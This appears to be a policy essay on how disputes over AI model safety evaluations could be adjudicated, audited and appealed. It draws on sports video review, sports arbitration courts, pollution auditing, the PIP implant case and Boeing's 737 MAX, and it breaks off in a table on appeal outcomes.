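*Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz et al., 2020) covers 2,195 football matches in 13 countries. VARs made 9,732 checks of incidents that could have changed a match, and half of these took 22 seconds or less. Only 795 checks led to a full review, about one for every three matches. The median review took 62 seconds when the referee went to look at a screen, and 15 seconds when the referee relied on the VAR.

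After VARs intervened, the share of correct decisions rose from 92.1% to 98.3%, so review removed nearly four-fifths of the errors. It usually added little time, but medians hide the occasional long waits that annoy crowds. "Correct" is also harder to define for some decisions than for others. Cameras can show whether a ball crossed a line, but whether a push deserves a penalty is a matter of opinion, even in slow motion.

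In 2019, after officials missed an obvious foul near the end of a playoff game, the NFL let coaches challenge rulings on pass interference (illegally hindering a player who is trying to catch the ball). Coaches and fans could not tell how bad a mistake had to be before reviewers would correct it, and the league dropped the rule after one season. Words like "substantial" in an AI framework would cause the same confusion.

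Video review also corrects clear mistakes better than it corrects bias. Böttger and Vischer (2024) examined 2,448 games and 1,880 incidents that VARs had reviewed, and found that VAR counteracted referees' favouritism only to a limited extent. This may be partly because the standard for changing a decision is high. A referee who gives one team the benefit of every close call may never make a clear mistake. Larkfield could similarly avoid clear mistakes while resolving every doubtful choice about its trial in its own favour.

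A wrong ruling can stand even when the video reviewer judges the play correctly. In September 2023, an assistant referee wrongly ruled out a Liverpool goal against Tottenham for offside. The video assistant referee saw that the player was onside but thought the goal had been awarded, so he told the referee that the check was complete. He noticed the mistake seconds later, but play had restarted and the rules did not let him stop it, so the goal remained disallowed. The body that runs England's referees later published audio of the exchange. People who review AI safety decisions should therefore repeat the ruling under review before confirming it, and should be able to reopen a decision after the AI system is released.

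Being corrected may also change how officials behave. *Football referees issue more yellow cards following VAR interventions* (2024) reports that referees gave twice as many yellow cards per minute after an intervention, although the number of fouls hardly changed. Perhaps they wanted to reassert their authority, or the players had become angrier. If an official's decision about one model had just been publicly overturned, the developer might reasonably worry about how that official would treat its next model.

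### Baseball's robot umpires

In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge an umpire's ruling on whether a pitch was a ball or a strike. Cameras then check whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, which is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height (Baseball Savant, *ABS Dashboard*, 2026). Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

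Over the regular season, players made 10,557 challenges, or 4.35 per game, and won 54% of them. Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reports that catchers won 59%, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers and pitchers play for the same side and want the same ruling, so their interests can't explain the gap, but the catcher has a much better view of where the ball crossed the plate. In the Larkfield case, Dahl saw the trial from the inside, which is a good reason to let employees, as well as outside evaluators, start a review.

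Players challenge only the rulings they think are wrong, so the 54% overstates the umpires' error rate. Three weeks into the season, players had challenged about 2.6% of ball and strike rulings, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. If they won 54% of those challenges, review changed about 1.4% of all rulings. Umpires were wrong about 7% of the time in 2025, based on the accuracy figure in FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, so challenges corrected perhaps one mistake in five. That estimate is rough because the two sources may use different strike zones, but it suggests that a limited-challenge system leaves most mistakes uncorrected.

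Players also challenged on weaker grounds when more was at stake. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), which covers games up to mid-June, puts their success rate at 53% overall, 47% at the most important moments and 41% with the bases loaded. This was probably sensible, because a challenge with a 40% chance of success is worth making when several runs depend on it. Similarly, an adjudicator should block a model at a low probability of danger when wrongly clearing it would do great harm. Challenging more often doesn't always lower the success rate. In the playoffs, teams challenged more often and batters won a larger share of their challenges than before, according to Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026).

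Teams that still had both challenges won 60% of those they made in the first inning but only 36% of those they made in the ninth, which is normally the last. Unused challenges expire when the game ends, so teams probably used their remaining ones on calls they were unlikely to overturn.

Some teams also used challenges much better than others. By one calculation cited by the Associated Press, the Cincinnati Reds gained 16.8 runs over the season from challenges, while Cleveland lost 13.4, although both teams had the same number of challenges per game. A well-funded evaluator would probably choose its challenges better than a small one.

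Baseball handles other disputes, such as whether a runner was out, with video replay, and reviewers need "clear and convincing" evidence to reverse a call. Associated Press' *The Houston Astros were the most successful team in 2025 video review* (2025) reports that teams made 1,197 of these challenges in 2025. Reviewers reversed 54.8% of the calls and confirmed 17.3%. They let the other 27.9% stand because they lacked the evidence to reverse them, so the umpire's original call decided the outcome in those cases.

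The umpires started another 149 reviews themselves, and only 25.5% of those changed the ruling. Teams seem to be better than officials at finding mistakes worth reviewing, though the two groups call for reviews of somewhat different kinds of play.

### Referees under pressure, and what publicity does

Neutral officials have no stake in who wins, but they are still open to pressure. At the end of a football match, the referee adds time to make up for stoppages. Chicago Booth's *Are You Blind, Ref?* explains that many referees don't keep track of how long play has stopped, and that the rules give them discretion over how much time to add.

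Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast (2005), in *Favoritism Under Social Pressure*, found that referees in Spain used their discretion over the length of games to help the home team. They shortened close games when the home team was ahead and lengthened them when it was behind. The bias changed when winning became more valuable, and it varied with the size and make-up of the crowd. The researchers concluded that referees favored the home team to please the people in the stadium, without needing to be bribed.

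*Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (Bekes, 2024) later confirmed the bias with more detailed data. In games with a one-goal difference, referees added 13 seconds more on average when the home team was losing than when it was winning.

Garicano and colleagues found no such bias in games that were not close, so someone who checked only a referee's average over a whole season could easily miss it. An AI adjudicator may likewise be fair in easy cases and favour whoever applies the most pressure in hard ones, so anyone looking for bias should examine the close cases separately. Replacing discretion with measurement where one is available would also help. An adjudicator who can extend a hold "for as long as necessary" has the same freedom as a referee who adds time without measuring the stoppages.

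Bias can also come from the official's own background. Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers studied more than a decade of fouls in the NBA, the American basketball league, and found that players received up to 4% fewer fouls when their race matched that of the refereeing crew. Referees make quick decisions in front of thousands of people and cameras, and the league already monitored their work, but the pattern showed up only when researchers combined many games. *Favoritism and Referee Bias in European Soccer* describes research that found a similar pattern in baseball, where pitchers did better when the umpire shared their race or ethnicity.

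The NBA study became front-page news in 2007. Price and Wolfers, working with Devin Pope, later compared the seasons before and after the publicity. The bias had continued after their original data ended, but it disappeared once the story came out. The league had apparently not changed its training or incentives in response, so the most likely explanation is that referees learned about the bias and corrected themselves. This is encouraging, but it is one episode in one league.

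Baseball umpires have also improved while cameras recorded their mistakes. FanGraphs reports that their accuracy reached a record 92.83% in 2025, and that they had set a new record every year of pitch tracking except 2024. Better training and younger umpires could explain part of this. In 2026, stadium screens began showing their mistakes too, and CBS Sports quotes someone in the game who thought this made umpires "bear down".

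Publishing adjudicators' accuracy records would be harder in AI safety than in sports, because an adjudicator might make ten rulings in a career instead of hundreds in a day. An adjudicator who is wrong 10% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten right, and one who is wrong 20% of the time has an 11% chance. A perfect record would therefore be weak evidence of which one was better. People also find out late, or never, whether a ruling was right. If an adjudicator wrongly blocks Larkfield 3, nobody will see that its release would have been harmless.

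An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by giving all its adjudicators the same practice cases, some with known answers, and publishing the results. It could also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the developer's name. For real cases, it could publish each adjudicator's estimate of the danger alongside the results of any later test.

### A court that one side built

Athletes who contest a ban usually have to go to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, Switzerland. The International Olympic Committee set it up in 1984 and paid its expenses. In 1993, Switzerland's highest court said the CAS should be more independent of the committee, and a separate council took over the following year.

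Claudia Pechstein, a German speed skater, challenged this arrangement. In 2009, her sport's international federation banned her for two years because of her blood profile, and the CAS upheld the ban. She argued that the CAS was not independent of the federations. Her case reached the European Court of Human Rights together with that of Adrian Mutu, a footballer who had to pay Chelsea more than €17 million after testing positive for cocaine.

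The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *CASE OF MUTU AND PECHSTEIN v. SWITZERLAND* (2018) describes how the council then worked. Sports organisations appointed 12 of its 20 members. Those 12 chose four more to protect athletes' interests, and the 16 together chose four independent members. The council drew up a closed list of about 300 arbitrators, three-fifths of whom were to come from names that sports organisations had proposed. Pechstein could pick one of her three arbitrators, but only from this list. Arbitrators served renewable four-year terms, and the council could remove them after giving only brief reasons.

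Pechstein could not realistically refuse any of this, because the alternative was to give up professional skating. The judges therefore treated her arbitration as compulsory and held the CAS to the standards of a fair trial. They did not consider Mutu's arbitration compulsory, because the rules of FIFA, which governs world football, had left him free to use an ordinary court.

The judges nevertheless decided by five votes to two that the CAS had been independent enough. They accepted that sports organisations had real influence over appointments, but found that Pechstein had given no evidence that individual arbitrators on the list were biased. The Olympic movement paid about 60% of the CAS's budget and users' fees covered the rest, but this did not worry the judges, because governments also pay for the courts that hear cases against them.

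That comparison is only partly convincing, because a government's judges usually have secure jobs, whereas CAS arbitrators depended on the council for both their place on the list and their next term. The two dissenting judges made the stronger point that the court would never accept an employment tribunal made up almost entirely of employers' representatives, even if the member who heard a particular case happened to be fair.

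The majority's approach may suit a court deciding whether to throw out an old ruling. Someone designing an AI panel can be stricter, because they can change an appointment rule in advance without proving that anybody is biased. If developers could propose three-fifths of the experts on a list, the panel would look unfair to Osier even if every member was honest.

Pechstein did win on one point. All seven judges agreed that the CAS should have granted her request for a public hearing, because the facts were in dispute and the ban damaged her reputation. They awarded her €8,000. Fair-trial law allows closed sessions for reasons such as national security, so an AI panel could hear dangerous details in private and the rest of the case in public.

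The CAS had already made changes by then. In its *Statement on the decision made by the ECHR* (2018), it said that most council members now came from outside the sports organisations, and that those organisations had lost their special right to propose arbitrators. Under a later reform, a membership commission proposes names for the list of arbitrators. Kocasakal, in *Avrupa İnsan Hakları Mahkemesi’nin Pecshtein Kararı Çerçevesinde CAS’ın Tarafsızlığı ve Bağımsızlığı*, calls this inadequate because the council controls who sits on the commission, and suggests that athletes should elect council members directly.

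### When courts check the tribunal

Two rulings in 2025 gave ordinary courts a larger role. Caster Semenya, a South African Olympic champion runner, had challenged rules that required some female athletes with high natural testosterone to lower it before competing in certain events. The CAS upheld the rules in 2019, and the Swiss court rejected her appeal in 2020. On 10 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Swiss court should have examined the CAS ruling more thoroughly. White & Case's *European Court of Human Rights delivers final ruling* explains that the case called for "particularly rigorous" review because the arbitration was compulsory and basic civil rights were at stake.

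The judgment was narrow. The independence of the CAS was not at issue, as Bastianon and Colucci (2025) point out, and the judges did not decide whether the testosterone rules were lawful. Semenya had begun her challenge in 2018 (Weible, Cerqueira and Viret, 2025), so it took seven years to establish that a court had not examined her case closely enough, whereas an AI model might be obsolete within a year.

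Three weeks later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by the Belgian football club Seraing. FIFA had punished the club over deals that gave investors a share in players' future transfer fees. The judges accepted that compulsory arbitration can be legitimate, partly because it lets a sport settle disputes uniformly, according to White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling*. But they ruled that courts in EU countries must be able to check in depth whether a CAS award is consistent with the basic principles of EU law. Agence Europe's *National courts have power to review decisions of arbitral tribunals* adds that courts can do this even if neither party asks.

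But Wolters Kluwer's *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review” in (Sports) Arbitration* warns that the ruling invites courts to interfere with arbitration outside the usual procedures. A club that loses at the CAS can now hope for a better result in its home courts, and courts in different countries may decide differently.

Evaluators could easily end up in Pechstein's position. Suppose Larkfield and its rivals require outsiders to agree, before testing their models, to take every dispute to a tribunal the companies set up. Osier could refuse, but then it would have no models to test. Osier's signature would be no more voluntary than Pechstein's, and a court should check the tribunal's rulings just as carefully. The companies could make such a tribunal more acceptable by giving up control of its list, appointments and budget.

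### Two challenges for Osier

Baseball's rule could work for Larkfield 3 with some changes. Suppose Osier and Larkfield each get two challenges and keep any that succeed. To make a challenge, a side must identify a specific weakness in the other's evidence and propose a test for it. A neutral laboratory then decides, and the release is delayed for up to a month.

Osier first challenges the version of the model that Larkfield tested. The laboratory checks Larkfield's records, confirms that the model refused many of the volunteers' questions, and upholds the challenge. Osier then argues that two hours was too short. Larkfield's framework doesn't specify a length, so the two-hour trial would stand under a "clear and obvious" standard, as did the 28% of baseball rulings that reviewers could neither confirm nor reverse. Larkfield could also use a challenge of its own, perhaps to allege that Osier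 coached its volunteers.

The laboratory should decide the question of length afresh instead of deferring to Larkfield. Leagues defer to the first ruling because it came from a neutral umpire, but Larkfield, which made the first ruling here, is a party to the dispute.

The limit rewards challengers who are usually right. If Osier wins 80% of its challenges, it can make ten on average before it has lost two, compared with two or three if it wins only 20%. But ten challenges in a row could mean ten months of delay, so each side should have to file all its challenges together. A side that wins, or doesn't use its allowance, could carry it over to the next model. That would remove the incentive to use up remaining challenges on weak cases just before a launch.

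Someone could get extra challenges by setting up several nonprofits, so a regulator would have to decide who qualifies. A more serious problem is that Osier might use up its challenges and then discover something alarming. A baseball league can tolerate many uncorrected mistakes because most do little harm and they tend to even out over a season. A wrongful clearance of Larkfield 3 might cost billions of dollars, and no later ruling would make up for it. The NFL automatically reviews every score, whether or not a coach complains, and an AI law could likewise require review of every model whose results come close to a danger threshold. Challenges would then deal with the remaining disputes.

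Even so, the laboratory could not settle a case as clearly as baseball's cameras do. The league fixed the strike zone before the season, so a pitch is either in it or not. Developers can revise their thresholds between models, as Anthropic did. A new trial of Larkfield 3 would take weeks and might produce a ratio of 1.9, with enough uncertainty that both sides could say it supported them. The adjudicator would still need a burden of proof to decide such a case.

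Osier also has less access to the evidence than a baseball team does. Both teams watch the same pitch, and the league's cameras belong to neither of them, but Larkfield holds the records of its own trial. Without Dahl, Osier might never have learned that the volunteers used a model that refused their questions. If Osier can't see the records, it could waste both challenges on guesses. Larkfield should therefore have to give Osier the trial's design, the model version and the full results, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, before the time limit for challenges starts to run.

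## Can certification bodies be trusted when the developer pays them?

Larkfield could prevent some of Osier's challenges by having an outsider check its trial before the launch. Companies in many industries get this kind of check through certification, and the company that wants the certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier.

### From a standard to a certificate

A standard-setter writes the requirements for a certificate. An accreditor checks that certification bodies, or certifiers, are competent and impartial. A certifier then examines the company and issues the certificate.

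Anthropic went through this process in January 2025, when it obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The audit firm Schellman examined Anthropic and issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American accreditor, had approved Schellman.

ISO 42001 covers how a company manages AI, including whether it assigns responsibility for risks, assesses them regularly and corrects its mistakes. A company could do all this and still release a dangerous model because its tests missed something. Nobody in this chain ruled on whether Claude was dangerous. The certificate also covers only part of a company's work at one point in time. Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year, while a developer may change its models every few weeks.

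A process audit of Larkfield could confirm that the company ran its trial, kept the results and had the right executive sign them. It might also find Dahl's complaint. But the two-hour trial with a half-refusing model would probably pass, because Larkfield's framework doesn't forbid it. To rule on Larkfield 3, somebody would have to run a better trial and decide whether the result exceeded the threshold.

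Process audits are still useful. They cost less than testing every model, and they can reveal poor record-keeping, which makes a developer's tests hard to trust. But customers, and perhaps judges, may treat a certificate of good management as a ruling that the product is safe.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

The best evidence on who should hire and pay a certifier comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire outside auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed specialists in engineering, chemistry and biology, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

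But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost 40,000 to do properly, according to J-PAL, a research network that tests social policies. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants in each region for four changes:

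- A random draw decided which auditor the plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated some of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat check was 20%.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended partly on how well its readings matched the repeat checks.

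The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the same agencies made surprise checks at a random sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. For particulates, the fine dust that damages lungs, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. They reported nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, although only 19% were actually in that range. A reading just below the limit probably attracted less attention than a very low one would have.

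The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Averaged over all pollutants, it closed 50% to 70% of the gap between the auditors' readings and those from repeat checks. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. So the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

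The plants also cut their pollution by 28%, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Honest reports would have achieved much less if the plants hadn't expected the regulator to act on them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed, though they found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

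Gujarat made random assignment of auditors permanent in 2015, and the new rules also required someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Plants still pay for their audits, but they pay a fixed amount and software picks the auditor. This seems a sensible compromise, because a client's money does most harm when the client can switch auditors the next year.

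### Could AI copy this with a handful of evaluators?

There are far fewer AI companies to audit. Twelve developers had published frontier safety frameworks by February 2026, and few outsiders can test a model's skill at virology or hacking.

A lottery among three evaluators would sometimes pick one without the right expertise. But the lottery mattered in Gujarat because a plant couldn't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. A regulator could achieve much the same by rotating assignments among the three evaluators, provided that developers couldn't refuse the one assigned or offer it other work.

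Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Contributions to a pool should be compulsory, because if one large developer could leave a pool of five or six, the evaluators would still have to worry about offending it.

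Repeat checks would have to be more frequent for AI evaluators than for factory auditors, because evaluators do fewer audits. If each audit has a 20% chance of being checked, a team that audits 15 plants a year has a 96% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁵), while an evaluator that does two audits a year has only a 36% chance. A government laboratory could instead repeat part of every audit. Evaluators shouldn't do this for each other, because each would have a reason to go easy on a rival that might soon be checking it. AI tests are easier to repeat in one respect, because a developer can store an exact copy of a model, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

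Paying for accuracy is harder to transfer to AI evaluation. Larkfield and Osier could both run honest trials and get different results, 1.6 and 2.4. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second laboratory, an evaluator that found something alarming and unexpected might leave it out. Such bonuses should be limited to measurements that ought to give the same result every time.

### Breast implants that nobody opened

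Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with industrial-grade silicone instead of approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

To sell implants in Europe, PIP needed approval from a *notified body*, usually a private organisation that a government has authorised to check products. PIP hired and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland maintained its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves. PIP's staff knew when inspectors were coming and hid the industrial silicone. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported ruptured implants.

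PIP had collapsed, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland. CMS's *PIP-case* (2017) describes the case of one of them, a German patient called Mrs Schmitt. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved gel. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. It did have to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a product might break the rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) pointed out that national courts still had to decide on liability under their own laws.

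French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable to women with PIP breast implants. A commercial court in Toulon ruled against the company in November 2013, but an appeal court reversed the ruling in July 2015, according to Yeo's *TÜV Rheinland's legal woes over PIP will strengthen NBs sector* (2015). Hundreds of women then faced repaying their damages, until France's highest court overturned the appeal ruling in October 2018. By then, a separate trial had ended with an order for TÜV Rheinland to set aside €60 million for 20,000 other women, Medical Xpress (2018) reported. In 2021, the Paris Court of Appeal held the company liable to some women but not to many others, a point that TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) emphasises. In Germany, the company won more than 240 rulings, according to its own *PIP breast implants* (2023).

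TÜV Rheinland has always said that the fraud was undetectable. That may be true of an announced visit to look at paperwork the company has prepared. But a French court thought a thorough inspection would have exposed the fraud, as CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* explains. EU law now requires surprise audits of companies that make high-risk medical devices.

An evaluator who took Larkfield's word for which version of the model it had tested would be in the same position as TÜV Rheinland. Server logs could serve the same purpose as PIP's invoices, because they would show which version the volunteers had used. The evaluator should have a right to see them without first finding evidence of wrongdoing.

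### Boeing's engineers, acting for the government

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft but delegates much of the checking to employees of the manufacturers. Boeing, for example, paid the salaries of the engineers who acted on the FAA's behalf there.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A single faulty sensor could trigger it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

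Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but important FAA staff did not know the full extent of the change. In 2020, investigators for a House of Representatives committee concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. Several years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic". Some of the engineers who acted for the FAA knew about this test, but the investigators found no sign that they had told the agency. Of those engineers who responded to an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% reported what they saw as possible undue pressure.

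Boeing bore most of the legal consequences. In January 2021, it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution for conspiring to defraud the FAA. This included about $1.8 billion for airlines and $500 million for the families of the dead. A jury acquitted a former Boeing pilot in 2022, and a judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request. The FAA was largely safe from lawsuits, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that people generally can't sue it for negligently certifying an aircraft.

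TÜV Rheinland was independent of PIP's managers but saw too little of the factory. Boeing's engineers could see far more, but their managers controlled their careers. Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more say over who does certification work and by penalising managers who interfere with it.

California is considering a version of this arrangement for AI. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers should have to accept evaluators embedded in the company. These evaluators could have the access that Boeing's engineers had, but they would need an employer that didn't depend on the developer. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes state assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let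 us back in." The remark is secondhand, but it describes the same incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits.

### Europe's notified bodies for AI

The EU AI Act gives notified bodies a role in checking some "high-risk" systems, such as AI in certain medical devices and some systems that identify people by their faces. National authorities designate these bodies, which must be independent of the developer. But the developer can generally choose among them and pays for the work, as PIP did. One exception is biometric systems for the police or immigration authorities, which a public authority checks instead.

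Developers assess their own compliance for most other high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Larkfield 3 wouldn't need a certificate from a notified body, because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models directly. A hospital might therefore buy a certified diagnostic tool built on Larkfield 3, even though no notified body had examined whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

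### Auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that private auditors examine AI developers as whole organisations. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential information about models, security, computing power and internal decisions. They would check whether the developer's claims were true and whether its practices were good enough, and they could choose their own tests instead of just confirming the developer's. Several of the authors work at organisations that evaluate AI, which would probably benefit if auditing grew as they recommend.

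The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter.

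A hospital or an insurer relying on a "level 1" audit would know that the auditor had depended on the developer for much of the evidence. The women who received PIP's implants weren't warned about what TÜV Rheinland hadn't checked. Under the proposal, findings would also lapse automatically when their key assumptions stopped being true, for example because the developer had changed the model.

Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress set up in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and use standard contracts, which are meant to stop developers from shopping for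 a favourable auditor.

The oversight body should be able to repeat tests as well as inspect paperwork. Gujarat already required auditors to be qualified, limited their repeat business and threatened them with decertification, but these rules did little while nobody remeasured the smoke. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

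Even a very good audit wouldn't bind Larkfield unless a law gave the auditor's finding some force.

### A certificate that helps in court

Fathom, a nonprofit that says it takes no corporate money, has proposed a plan to make developers want a verifier's approval. The government would choose outcomes, such as child safety or human control over AI systems, and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to work out how to test for them. Some federal bills also include licensed verifiers.

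A developer that passed would gain a *rebuttable presumption* in court. If someone later sued over harm from the model, the court would assume the developer had taken proper care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Shana Mansbach of Fathom expects approval to also help developers get insurance and win customers, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026).

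California has now enacted a much weaker version. Fathom sponsored SB 813, which originally offered certified developers what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive drafts. At first, certification would have been an affirmative defence, a ground on which a developer could defeat a lawsuit. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption, and legislators then removed that too. Under the law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

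Nobody has to use an IVO. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating them, and Fathom (2026) reported that Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September to speed up that work. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois went further by requiring annual audits of large developers.

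Under the final version of SB 813, auditors assess the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law, rather than whether a model meets minimum safety requirements, as an earlier draft proposed. IVOs must still show that they can assess a model's risks, but this kind of audit is closer to what TÜV Rheinland said it did at PIP.

The law lets an IVO charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. That rule is sensible but weak, because the prospect of being hired again can also encourage an IVO to write a favourable report.

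### Would developers shop for a lenient verifier?

Approval is worth a lot of money because it brings legal protection, so a developer that can choose its verifier has a strong incentive to choose a lenient one. Suppose three licensed verifiers each have a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their errors are independent. If the developer can try all three and needs only one approval, its chance of getting a dangerous model approved is 49% (1 − 0.8³), even if every verifier is honest. Verifiers would also notice if lenient competitors were getting more of the work, and might lower their own standards to compete.

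Evidence from credit ratings suggests that this worry is realistic. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. A mistaken presumption that the developer was careful would also do the most harm to injured people, who would have to prove carelessness from records that the developer holds.

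Supporters of the model can reply that the government would license the verifiers and could shut down lenient ones. The presumption can also be rebutted, so a developer that deceived its verifier could still lose in court. Mansbach argues that competition would push verifiers to improve their tests. If approval brings no legal benefit, few developers may volunteer for a thorough examination, and the public would then learn less.

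The last point is serious for California, where audits are voluntary and now offer only a modest advantage in court. The others depend on details. A regulator can revoke a licence only if it discovers bad work, so repeat checks matter. Competition improves tests when the customer wants an accurate answer, but Larkfield mostly wants a favourable one. An insurer would be a better customer, because it loses money if a verifier misses something. But insurers cap their payouts. If Larkfield's policy paid at most $1 billion, its insurer would have no financial reason to care whether an attack cost $2 billion or $1 trillion.

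A legislature that still wanted to offer the presumption could prevent most of the shopping by having the regulator assign the verifier. Larkfield would get one assessment per model, and any repeat would go on a public record alongside the first result. Larkfield would lose the presumption if it had withheld evidence or changed the model significantly after approval. The presumption should also cover only the dangers the verifier had tested for, so approval for child safety would not help Larkfield in a lawsuit over a biological weapon.

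## Who should be able to appeal, and to whom?

A verifier, a judge or a panel will sometimes be wrong about a model like Larkfield 3, however carefully the regulator chose them. An appeal gives someone else a chance to correct the ruling. But appeals take time, and because reviewers also make mistakes, more appeals don't always mean fewer errors.

### Why let the loser decide whether to appeal?

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995) that losing parties often know whether the ruling against them was a mistake. He reasoned that letting them start appeals uses that knowledge, and takes few resources because the reviewer hears only some of the cases.

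Suppose a first adjudicator makes 100 rulings and gets 15 wrong. A reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong rulings it hears, but also 10% of the right ones. If it rehears all 100, it misses three errors and wrongly reverses 8.5 of the 85 right rulings, so 11.5 errors remain. If instead the losers appeal all 15 wrong rulings and only 20 of the right ones, the reviewer still misses three errors but wrongly reverses only two right rulings. Five errors remain, and the reviewer has heard 35 cases instead of 100.

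Rehearing every case can even increase the number of wrong rulings. With these error rates, reviewing a batch of rulings reduces errors only if more than one in nine were wrong to begin with. If the first adjudicator had made ten errors instead of 15, rehearing all 100 cases would leave 11.

The argument depends on people appealing less often when they deserved to lose. A modest cost should discourage those appeals, since they have only a 10% chance of succeeding. But if a reversal is worth $100 million to Larkfield, a 10% chance is worth $10 million, far more than its lawyers would charge, so Larkfield would appeal every block, deserved or not. A $20 million filing fee would discourage this, but Osier couldn't afford to appeal at all.

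A better filter is a short application, which the reviewer reads before deciding whether to hear the case. Shavell (2010) analyses this kind of discretionary review and notes that the person appealing may not gain from a reversal in the same way as society. For example, a ruling on what "substantial help" means would guide every later developer, but Osier might not have the money to seek one.

The reviewer also has to judge each case on its evidence. If the reviewer treated an appeal as a sign that the first ruling was wrong, everyone who lost would appeal, and appeals would no longer help identify wrong rulings.

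### What happens if only developers can appeal?

Suppose ten of the 15 errors are wrongful clearances and five are wrongful blocks, and the 20 correct rulings that people appeal are split evenly between blocks and clearances. A developer has no reason to appeal a clearance, so if only developers can appeal, the reviewer sees just the five wrongful blocks and ten correct ones.

| | Wrongful blocks left | Wrongful clearances left | Total errors |
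|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 5 | 10 | 15 |
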